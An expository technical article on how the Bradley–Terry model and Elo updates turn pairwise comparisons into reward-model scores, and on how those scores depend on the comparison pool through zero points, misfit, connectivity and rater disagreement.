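# Do learned preference scores depend on which responses happened to be compared?

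## How pairwise comparisons become scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how much people would like the response. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use the scores to train the language model that writes the responses (the policy), to choose among several drafts, or to check whether a new version improves on the old one. The statistical method for turning comparisons into scores is about a century old and comes from chess, where it is still used to rate players.

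Suppose two teams each build a reward model. The first team collected its training pairs from an early, clumsy chatbot, and the second from a much better one. For the same answer to the same question, the first model returns 2.0 and the second returns −0.5. The two scores should agree if a score depends only on the response. But a score may also reflect the comparison pool, which is the set of responses that raters compared and how often they compared each pair. In that case, the scores can differ even if neither team made a mistake, and they are not on the same scale.

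### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo update

Ernst Zermelo described the method for chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and it took their name, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). The Bradley–Terry model gives each item $i$ one score, $u_i$, and assumes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

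Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The odds of $i$ beating $j$ are then $e^{u_i-u_j}$, so their logarithm (the log-odds) equals the difference between the two scores.

This formula follows from one requirement, that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. This is a much stronger requirement than a consistent ranking. If A beat C only 75 percent of the time, the order A, B, C would still be consistent, but the model would be wrong.

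To fit the scores, a statistician chooses the values that make the observed results most probable. That amounts to minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(u_{\text{winner}} - u_{\text{loser}}).$$

The loss is close to zero when the winner has a much higher score than the loser. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when the loser has the higher score.

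Chess organizers do not refit every player's score after every game. The Elo system, named after Arpad Elo, adjusts two ratings at a time. When Alice plays Bob, her rating changes as follows:

$$r_A \leftarrow r_A + \eta\,\bigl(S - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\bigr).$$

Here $S$ is 1 if Alice wins and 0 if she loses, and η sets the step size. Bob's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The bracket is the slope of the loss for that one game, so each update is a small step toward the Bradley–Terry fit. In their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the update as an online stochastic gradient step, a method also used to train neural networks. With a step size of 20 points, a player with a 73 percent chance of winning gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. If the 73 percent is right, the gains and losses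 cancel over many games.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, wrote down the average movement for a whole population of players. Let $P_{ij}$ be the true probability that $i$ beats $j$, and let $Q_{ij}$ be the share of all games that $i$ and $j$ play against each other, the comparison frequencies. Player $i$'s rating has no average tendency to rise or fall when

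$$\sum_j Q_{ij}\,\bigl(P_{ij} - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\bigr) = 0.$$

They proved that exactly one set of ratings (with the total held constant) satisfies this for every player, provided the schedule links all the players directly or through others. That set is also the maximum-likelihood fit. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, every bracket in the equation can be zero, so the frequencies $Q_{ij}$ drop out. Otherwise, only the weighted sums of the brackets can all be zero, so the ratings depend on how often each pair was compared.

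Elo ratings use a different unit from log-odds. On the Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so one unit of log-odds is 400/2.303, or about 174 Elo points. If two responses' scores differ by 1 unit of log-odds, the higher-scoring response has odds of 2.72 to 1, so it wins 73 percent of the time. A difference of 2 units, or 347 Elo points, means it wins 88 percent of the time.

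Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the same factor to convert between crowdworkers' votes and reward-model scores. On held-out data, a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons picked the winner about as often as its score gaps implied. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. So within the range of the training data, a one-unit gap corresponds roughly to the win rate the formula predicts.

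### Training on chosen and rejected responses

A reward model puts responses in the place of chess players. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr),$$

where $r$ is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. The loss is the chess loss, letter for letter. The data look nothing like chess data.

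A chess player faces many opponents, and a chatbot on a public leaderboard is likewise compared with many others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models went through more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, by Fang and colleagues' count.

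If each of those responses had its own independent score, the score of a response that won its only comparison would rise without limit, because a higher score would always lower the loss. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

Reward models avoid this problem because one shared function produces all the scores. Responses with similar features get similar scores, so a judgment on one pair affects the scores of thousands of other responses, including ones no rater has seen. The drawback is that a response's score is always a prediction from the results of similar responses, not a record of its own results, and the pool determines which similar responses are available.

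The meaning of the predicted probability depends on what is assumed about the raters. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that yields the Bradley–Terry formula: every response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks the response with the higher total, and the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the probability reflects variation among annotators, so a gap of one unit between two responses' values means that 73 percent of annotators would choose the better response.

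Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same loss without a separate reward network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy π should earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same language model before preference training. A parameter β sets the weight of the penalty. This goal has an exact solution:

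$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the loss contains only such differences. DPO therefore replaces the reward with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, called the implicit reward, and trains the policy directly. With β at 0.1, a response that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has an implicit reward of 0.30, and one that is half as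 likely has an implicit reward of −0.07. The difference of 0.37 implies that raters would choose the first response about 59 percent of the time.

### What comparisons can never fix

Adding 5 to every chess rating doesn't change any predicted result. With reward models, raters almost always compare answers to the same prompt, so adding even a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss. Answers to a tax question could all score around 40 and answers to a request for a poem around −3, and no number of same-prompt comparisons would show that this gap is wrong.

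This is often harmless. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant lead to the same optimal policy. Such a constant also doesn't change which of several answers to one prompt scores highest. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selection across prompts, tested this with eighteen rounds of subtracting one offset per prompt, over 378 prompts, and found no change in the order of answers within any prompt.

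Problems arise when someone interprets the raw score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered this in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models into one. If each model adds its own constant to its scores for each prompt, the median or minimum across models is meaningless. They added a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)$, which pulls the midpoint of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

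Their penalty fixes the constant relative to the pool, as do the other common conventions, so a score of zero means average for that pool. Some developers shift the rewards so that the average over the training responses to each prompt is zero. To compare several reward models, Bai and colleagues added an offset that gave them all the same mean score on a test set. In Elo systems, the loser's points go to the winner, so the total stays constant until players join or leave, which can cause rating inflation.

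Centering each reward model's scores on its own pool of responses is enough to produce the two numbers in the opening example. If the early chatbot's responses were on average 2 units worse than the answer, and the later chatbot's were half a unit better, the answer would score 2.0 in the first pool and −0.5 in the second. The two reward models may still agree perfectly about every pair of responses. The 2.5-unit difference measures how much better the later chatbot's responses were on average.

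DPO's implicit rewards have a different zero. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, which fixes one constant for each prompt, and an implicit reward of zero means that the policy gives the response the same probability as the reference model does. This zero still depends on the choice of reference model and on β, even though it looks less arbitrary. Two DPO models can therefore have different zeros and give the same response different raw scores.

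Sun and colleagues, however, see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. Enough comparisons across prompts would fix the prompts' separate constants relative to one another, leaving a single constant for the whole scale. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale's unit, though not its zero, because it assumes a fixed amount of noise in the judgments. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary from response to response, which leaves the unit undetermined too. Recovering the unit requires additional information about how likely each response's value is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds.

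The two teams can therefore compare their reward models fairly by having both models score a second answer to the same question, then checking whether the difference between the two answers' scores is the same in each model. If both models score the first answer 1.2 units higher than the second, they agree on everything that comparisons can measure about these two answers.

### Four ways a score can depend on the pool

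The arbitrary zero point is the least harmful way a score can depend on the pool of compared responses, because subtracting one score from another removes it. If the differences between scores also change with the pool, the possible causes are model misfit, extrapolation, and sampling noise made worse by weak connectivity.

Sampling noise is ordinary. Raters judged a finite number of pairs, and another batch would have given slightly different scores. How much it matters for two particular items depends on connectivity, meaning how well the comparisons link them, directly or through others. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, made this precise by treating the pool as an electrical network in which every comparison is a wire between two items. When the Bradley–Terry model is true and the network of $n$ items is well enough connected, the error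 in the estimated gap between $i$ and $j$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

$R_{ij}$ is the electrical resistance between the two items if each comparison is treated as a wire with resistance 1, and $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the network is as a whole. A hundred direct comparisons are wires in parallel, so their resistance is 1/100. A chain of four links with a hundred comparisons each has a resistance of 4/100, which doubles the first term. For evenly matched items, the standard error on the gap between the two scores is about 35 Elo points with a hundred direct comparisons and about 70 with the chain.

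The way developers collect pairs can unintentionally leave few links between responses. A common method draws $N$ responses and pairs the best with another draw. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) shows that as $N$ grows, the comparisons shrink toward a star, with the top response at the center and hardly any links among the rest. Pairing the best with the worst shrinks them toward a single link. Few comparisons then constrain the scores of the middling responses. Reward models can partly compensate by using features that responses share, but *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that utilities are meaningful to compare only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. More comparisons in the right places solve these problems.

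Misfit, the gap between the true preference probabilities and the best that the chosen family of scores can express, remains however much data is collected. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters. Its scores can reproduce all 45 only if, for any three responses A, B and C, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Otherwise, the fit is a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs that raters compared most often. More data from the same pool would estimate that compromise more precisely, but a different pool can produce a different one, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan proved for Elo ratings.

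Rock–paper–scissors preferences are the textbook example of misfit, but the earlier example of A, B and C shows that preferences can fail to fit the model without forming a cycle. Good calibration does not rule out misfit either. Bai and colleagues' calibration check averages over all pairs with the same score gap, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Even when true scores exist, a neural network can introduce misfit if it cannot represent them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the data follow the model and studies when such a model can represent the data.

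A reward model extrapolates when it scores responses unlike any in the pool. The training data do little to constrain these scores, so they depend mostly on the network's other tendencies. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the scores can vary as a result. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, using five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed and five fine-tuning runs on each. On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and model size.

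The reward models began to disagree once the researchers used them to select responses. On both summaries and assistant dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must be near-ties among similar responses. But near-ties don't explain why reward models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model scored the responses it selected higher than reward models from other runs did. Part of each score came from the network's starting point rather than from the raters.

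Bai and colleagues split one dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Because both halves came from the same pool, a disagreement between reward models from different pools is weak evidence of pool dependence by itself. An experiment that varies the pool also needs a control that keeps the pool fixed and changes only the random seed or the sample.

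## When the best-fitting score must change with the pool

Misfit remains even with unlimited data, and it is enough by itself to make Elo ratings depend on the schedule. Hamilton and colleagues proved that unless the true log-odds add up along every chain of players, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Munos, Valko and colleagues proved a similar theorem for reward models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* rewrites the training loss in a form that explains both results.

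Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states the exact condition for a perfect fit. Write

$$\ell_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}$$

for the true log-odds of $i$ over $j$. In a connected pool, Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce every probability if and only if these log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared items, as in $\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=0$. Scores behave like heights here. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended.

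### Three responses and four pools

Suppose raters prefer response A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, but split evenly between A and C. Raters who disagree with one another can produce this pattern even if each is consistent. The log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 0. Scores that fit the first two pairs would put A 1.69 above C, but the even split requires A and C to have equal scores, so no scores can fit all three pairs.

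If raters compare only A with B and B with C, the scores have just two probabilities to match, and they match both. With C at 0, B gets 0.85 and A gets 1.69. These scores imply that A would beat C 84 percent of the time.

If raters instead compare only A with C and B with C, the fit is again perfect. A and C now have equal scores, and B's score is 0.85 higher. These scores imply that B would beat A 70 percent of the time, but A actually beats B 70 percent of the time.

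If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is a compromise, with scores of about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores predict win rates of 57 percent for A over B, 57 percent for B over C and 63 percent for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, but A's two predicted rates add up to 120 percent, the same total as its actual rates of 70 percent against B and 50 percent against C.

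| Share of comparisons | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B 50%, B–C 50% | 0.85 (147 Elo points) | 0.85 (147) | 1.69 (294) |
| One third each | 0.27 (47) | 0.27 (47) | 0.54 (94) |
| A–B 20%, A–C 40%, B–C 40% | 0 | 0.41 (70) | 0.41 (70) |
| A–C 50%, B–C 50% | −0.85 (−147) | 0.85 (147) | 0 |

The table lists differences between scores, so the arbitrary zero point does not affect them. The gap between A and B still ranges from 147 Elo points in A's favor to 147 in B's. In the two pools with only two pairs, the scores fit every comparison in the data perfectly, so there is no sign of misfit.

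The example contains no strict cycle, since A and C tie. Even a clear ranking with no ties can have the same problem. Hamilton and colleagues studied a game in which three players may choose only Rock or Scissors, with a coin toss to settle draws. In one version, players 1, 2 and 3 choose Rock 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time. Player 1 beats player 2 in 70 percent of games, player 2 beats player 3 in 70 percent, and player 1 beats player 3 in 90 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply that the last should be 84 percent. If only neighbors in the ranking play each other, player 1 is rated 294 Elo points above player 3. If players 1 and 3 meet directly and player 2 plays only player 3, the gap is 382 points.

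The compromise can reverse an order that the majority supports in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than any difference involving A. At one of the scales Xing considers, A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 88 percent of the time. If raters compare all pairs equally often, B scores about 0.12 higher than A, or 21 Elo points. B's frequent wins against C raise its average win rate to 64 percent, while A's is 60 percent.

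### The spanning-tree proof

Hamilton and colleagues prove their theorem with schedules that use as few pairs as possible. These schedules are spanning trees, which link all the players without forming a loop, so exactly one path connects any two players. With $m$ players, a tree has $m-1$ pairs, which is also the number of rating gaps that can be set freely. The gap for each pair in the tree can therefore equal that pair's true log-odds. At those ratings, no player's rating rises or falls on average, so these are the final ratings. The gap between two players who never meet is the sum of the log-odds along the path between them.

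Now suppose the log-odds do not sum to zero around some loop. Two paths connect any two players on the loop, one in each direction, and the log-odds along these paths add up to different totals. One spanning tree contains the first path and another contains the second. Each tree is a valid schedule with a unique set of final ratings, and the two schedules give different gaps between the same two players. In the example above, a schedule of A–B and B–C puts A 1.69 above C, while any tree that includes the pair A–C gives them equal ratings.

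Final ratings can also disagree when schedules include most pairings, as they do in real leagues, because the ratings change continuously with the comparison frequencies. If an organizer added a few games between all the remaining pairs to each tree, the ratings would move only slightly and still disagree. By the same argument, an intransitive game has infinitely many possible sets of final ratings. Hamilton and colleagues define a game's Elotope as the set of all ratings that some connected schedule can produce. It is a single point if the Bradley–Terry model holds, and it spreads out as the log-odds depart from the model.

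The theorem guarantees only that some two schedules disagree. Two particular schedules may still give the same ratings, or nearly the same.

### Pairs sampled from a policy

Reward-model data usually come from a more restricted pool, in which one policy writes both responses. Each pair's frequency is then proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities under that policy. Such a pool can't form a spanning tree over three responses, because a policy that sometimes writes each of A, B and C will sometimes produce every pair.

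Munos and colleagues proved that if the best-fitting reward for one policy mispredicts even one pair of responses, some other policy that produces the same responses in different proportions has a different best-fitting reward.

Their proof relies on average win rates. Leaving out the prompt, the best fit $r$ for a policy π satisfies, for every response $y$ that the policy can write,

$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,P(y \succ y') = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(y')\bigr).$$

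The left side is the share of comparisons that $y$ actually wins against the policy's own responses, and the right side is the share that the scores predict. The two sides can be equal even if the predictions are wrong for every individual opponent, as long as the errors cancel on average.

Suppose the scores overestimate how often $y$ beats some response $y'$, and a new policy writes $y'$ more often and every other response half as often. The old scores overestimate $y$'s average win rate against this new mix, because the error about $y'$ has more weight and the errors about other responses no longer cancel it. The new best fit has to match the new average, so it must differ from the old one. This proves only that the score gap between $y$ and at least one other response changes. That response need not be $y'$, although the theorem is stated for $y'$.

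The change can be large, even when raters' preferences among responses A, B and C stay fixed. If a policy writes A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, the best fit puts A 0.66 above B. If it writes C 80 percent of the time and A and B 10 percent each, the best fit puts B 0.50 above A, a shift of about 200 Elo points. Both pools contain every pair. B does better in the second pool because most of its comparisons are against C, which it usually beats, while A only ties with C.

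Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that raters prefer the first. This model can learn a separate probability for each pair, so it doesn't have to fit one pair worse to fit another better. With unlimited data, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair was compared. With limited data they still can, because the network has to generalize from the pairs in its training set. A preference model also doesn't give each response its own score, which many uses of reward models require.

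### The fit as a weighted projection

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows where the dependence on the pool enters. For unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

$$\sum_{i<j} Q_{ij}\, D\bigl(P_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(u_i-u_j)\bigr),$$

where

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probability $q$ equals the true probability $p$ and positive otherwise. $Q_{ij}$ is again the comparison frequency. Training therefore finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the truth on average, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the pool. A pair that raters never compare has a weight of zero, so an error on it doesn't affect the average. This is why scores trained on the pool of A–B and B–C could give a prediction of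 84 percent for a pair that is really even.

Both earlier results follow from this formula. Setting its slope to zero gives the condition for stable Elo ratings, and if the pairs come from a policy, the same step gives the rule about average win rates. Direct preference optimization uses a version of the formula in which the language model's probabilities replace the free scores.

When every probability is fairly close to one half, the problem becomes simpler still. Xing proves that the best-fitting scores are then approximately the solution to a weighted least-squares problem:

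$$\min_u \sum_{i<j} Q_{ij}\,\bigl(\ell_{ij} - (u_i-u_j)\bigr)^2.$$

In a space with one axis for each pair, the true log-odds are a point, and the log-odds that some set of scores can express form a flat surface. The fit is the point on the surface closest to the true point, called its projection. The comparison frequencies determine how much distance along each axis counts. Changing them generally changes the fit, unless the true point lies on the surface, in which case the fit is always the true point.

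For three items, the solution is easy to work out by hand. The log-odds in the example add up to 1.69 around the loop instead of zero. Least squares divides this error among the three pairs in inverse proportion to how often raters compare them. With equal frequencies, each pair gets a third of the error, or 0.565, so the gap between A and B is 0.847 − 0.565 = 0.282, close to the exact value of 0.27. If raters rarely compare one of the pairs, that pair gets most of the error, or all of it if they never compare it.

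How much this matters in practice depends on how far real preferences depart from the model. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the items are whole language models rather than single responses. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no scores can express accounted for 4.2 percent of their weighted sum of squares. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true, sampling noise alone produced 2.5 percent on average and reached 4.2 percent in less than 1 percent of runs.

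So the model is wrong for these votes, but only slightly. Xing's rough estimate of the misfit, after correcting for noise, is 0.0013 bits per comparison. By the paper's approximation, that is a typical discrepancy of about 15 Elo points per pair, compared with almost 100 in the A, B and C example. The evidence for misfit was also weaker, with a p-value of 0.06, when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. However, votes on whole models average over many prompts, and preferences between responses to a single prompt could fit better or worse.

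### When the pool does not matter

Conversely, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons connect all the items, the pool doesn't affect the gaps between fitted scores in the limit of unlimited data. The gaps would be the same even if raters spent 99 percent of their time on one pair or never compared A with C. At the true scores, every divergence in the sum is zero, which is the lowest the sum can be, whatever the weights. Any other scores that reached zero would have to match the true gap for every compared pair, and because those pairs link all the items, they would match the true gaps between all other pairs too.

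This guarantee depends on the model as much as on the data. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with the assumption that the items have a true order and the better item in any pair wins with the same fixed probability. Under this assumption, many connected pools leave some preferences undetermined, even with unlimited data on every compared pair.

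For example, suppose the fixed probability is 70 percent, and raters compare A with C and B with C. C loses to each of them 70 percent of the time. A might beat B 70 percent of the time or lose to B 70 percent of the time, and further comparisons with C would never show which. A Bradley–Terry model fit to the same data would give A and B equal scores and predict an even split between them, which is wrong in either case.

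For reward models, the guarantee also requires a network that can represent the true scores, and it does not cover responses unlike any in the pool.

### Drawing preferred and rejected responses independently

A developer can't easily check whether every loop of log-odds sums to zero, especially when most responses appear in only one comparison. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* offers a condition on how the pairs arise instead. Suppose that for each prompt $x$, the preferred response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes from a distribution $p_-$, and that the two draws are independent. Then the Bradley–Terry model fits the resulting preferences exactly, with scores

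$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y|x)}{p_-(y|x)}.$$

For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the dataset contains $y$ preferred to $y'$ in proportion to $p_+(y|x)\,p_-(y'|x)$, and the opposite result in proportion to $p_+(y'|x)\,p_-(y|x)$. The odds that $y$ is preferred are therefore $p_+(y|x)/p_-(y|x)$ divided by the same ratio for $y'$. This is the Bradley–Terry form, with each response's score equal to the log of its ratio. For example, a response that makes up 6 percent of the preferred responses and 2 percent of the rejected ones has a score of log 3, or about 1.10.

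Developers can satisfy the condition by design, for instance by taking preferred responses from a good generator and rejected ones from a bad generator. This guarantees that the model can fit, but the scores can still depend on the pool. If the developers switch to a bad generator that writes a particular response 12 percent of the time, that response's score falls from 1.10 to −0.69, relative to responses that the old and new bad generators write equally often. The Bradley–Terry model holds in both datasets, but the preferences have changed, because "preferred" here means only that the response came from the good generator.

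The Bradley–Terry model holds if the preferred and rejected responses are independent, but independence isn't necessary. When a rater chooses between two responses from the same chatbot, the responses are usually not independent, because if the rejected one is excellent, the preferred one probably is too. The model can still be exactly right in this case. The paper proves that whenever the model holds, some dataset with independent draws would have the same preferences, but the developers may have collected a different one.

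Editing one response into the other breaks independence much more severely. If a developer corrects a flawed response, the preferred response is almost a copy of the rejected one. The paper treats this as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data, but it isn't proof, because a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair has no loops that could violate the model. The more certain problem is poor connectivity. Each comparison shows that one correction was an improvement, but not how one corrected response compares with another. The reward model has to infer that from features the responses share.

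### Connectivity and finite data

The electrical-network bound described earlier limits the error in the gap between two items. For all the scores together, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the classical bound, which also requires the model to hold. For $d$ items with true scores in a fixed range and $n$ comparisons, the expected squared error, summed over all items, is at most a constant times

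$$\frac{d}{\lambda_2\, n}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \min_{v}\sum_{i<j}Q_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

The minimum is over all patterns $v$ whose entries sum to zero and whose squares sum to one.

The vector $v$ can be read as a pattern of errors in the scores. The sum measures how much that pattern would show up in the comparisons, and $\lambda_2$ is the sum's value for the pattern that shows up least. If raters almost never compare one group of responses with another, raising every score in the first group and lowering every score in the second would hardly change the predictions for the comparisons raters usually make, so $\lambda_2$ is close to zero and the bound is very large. If raters never compare the two groups, $\lambda_2$ is exactly zero and no amount of data can determine the gap between the groups' scores.

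For ten items, $\lambda_2$ is 0.22 if raters compare all pairs equally often, 0.11 if they compare one item with each of the others (a star), and 0.011 if they compare only neighbors along a chain. For the same number of comparisons, the bound on the squared error is therefore about 20 times as large for the chain as for the full set of pairs, and twice as large for the star. The star is reasonably efficient if the model holds, but it is a spanning tree and has no loops, so its data cannot be used to detect that the model is wrong.

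Choosing pairs at random works well, even with few comparisons per item. Fang and colleagues survey results for pools in which each pair of $n$ items is equally likely to be included. The largest error for any item shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, provided that the probability of including a pair is at least of order $(\log n)/n$. For 10,000 items, that is roughly nine opponents per item, up to a constant factor. Much sparser random pools tend to split into groups with no comparisons between them.

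A reward model cannot set each response's score independently, so it needs a different measure of connectivity. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* defines one by comparing any two reward functions that the network could represent. It divides their average squared disagreement about score gaps on the training pairs by the variance of their difference on the responses that the developers want to score. The smallest such ratio, $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$, is close to zero if two functions can agree on the training data and still disagree on those responses. For $m$ responses with independent scores and equal importance, $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ reduces to $m\lambda_2$.

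If the model holds and the network can represent the true scores, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average squared error in the score gaps is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\left(\mathfrak{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

leaving out constants that depend on the range of the scores. $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily the network can fit random labels. A more flexible network can represent more pairs of functions, so its connectivity on the same data can only be equal or lower.

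The researchers tested the role of connectivity on synthetic data with 16 items whose true scores they knew. They kept those scores fixed and varied how they chose the rejected responses. Connectivity was about 3.3 when they drew rejected responses uniformly, 0.03 when they drew almost all of them from the worst responses, and 0.006 when they drew almost all from the best. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The researchers also measured connectivity on real preference datasets.

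Better connectivity and more data bring the scores closer to the best fit, but they do not reduce the model's misfit. The same researchers showed this by building two sets of preferences with the same comparison frequencies and best-fitting scores. In the first set, the Bradley–Terry model held exactly. In the second, they added cycles by giving A extra wins over B, B extra wins over C, and C extra wins over A, all in equal numbers. Each response in a cycle gained as many wins as it lost, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same while the true probabilities moved away from those the scores predict.

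They then trained small networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons from each set. The typical error in the scores fell from about 0.25 to less than 0.10 for both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not. A developer who checked only whether the scores had converged would have missed this difference.

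This test kept the comparison frequencies fixed, so it confirms that training approaches the weighted projection but does not show that the projection moves when the frequencies change. The added cycles cancel only at those frequencies. If raters compared A with B twice as often while every preference probability stayed the same, A would gain more extra wins against B than it lost against C, and the best-fitting scores would change.

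## How disagreement among raters and near-duplicate responses shift scores

Pooled preferences can depart from the Bradley–Terry model even when every rater follows it exactly. Suppose half of the raters prefer response A to B at odds of 9 to 1 and B to C at 9 to 1, and therefore A to C at 81 to 1. The other half choose at random. Over the whole group, A beats B and B beats C 70 percent of the time each, and A beats C 74 percent of the time. Scores that match the first two figures would predict 84 percent for the third. Under the model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C, but pooling the raters averages their probabilities, which does not preserve that sum.

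If raters also disagree about the order, the group's preferences can form a cycle. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which 40 percent of raters rank the responses A, B, C; 30 percent rank them C, A, B; and 30 percent rank them B, C, A. Each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, with odds of 10 to 1 that they prefer a response to the one ranked just below it. Overall, A beats B 64 percent of the time, B beats C 64 percent, and C beats A 55 percent.

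Disagreement among raters is harmless when their biases follow the logistic pattern that Sun and colleagues describe, because the group then fits the model perfectly. Developers have little reason to expect that pattern when raters want different things.

### Average win rates and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which responses score highest when raters disagree. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They assume unlimited data, a score for each response that can be set independently of the others, all pairs compared equally often, and a small penalty on squared scores to keep them finite. Under these conditions, one response scores higher than another if and only if it has a higher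 average win rate.

This is the ranking that the Borda count, a voting method, produces. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot.

The theorem follows from the rule, described earlier, that the best-fitting scores must reproduce each response's actual average win rate. The penalty adds one term to that rule, as Procaccia and colleagues show. For a pool of $m$ responses, counting each response as tying with itself, the average win rate $W(x)$ satisfies

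$$W(x) = \lambda\, r(x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr),$$

where λ is proportional to the strength of the penalty. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every response, so a higher win rate always goes with a higher score.

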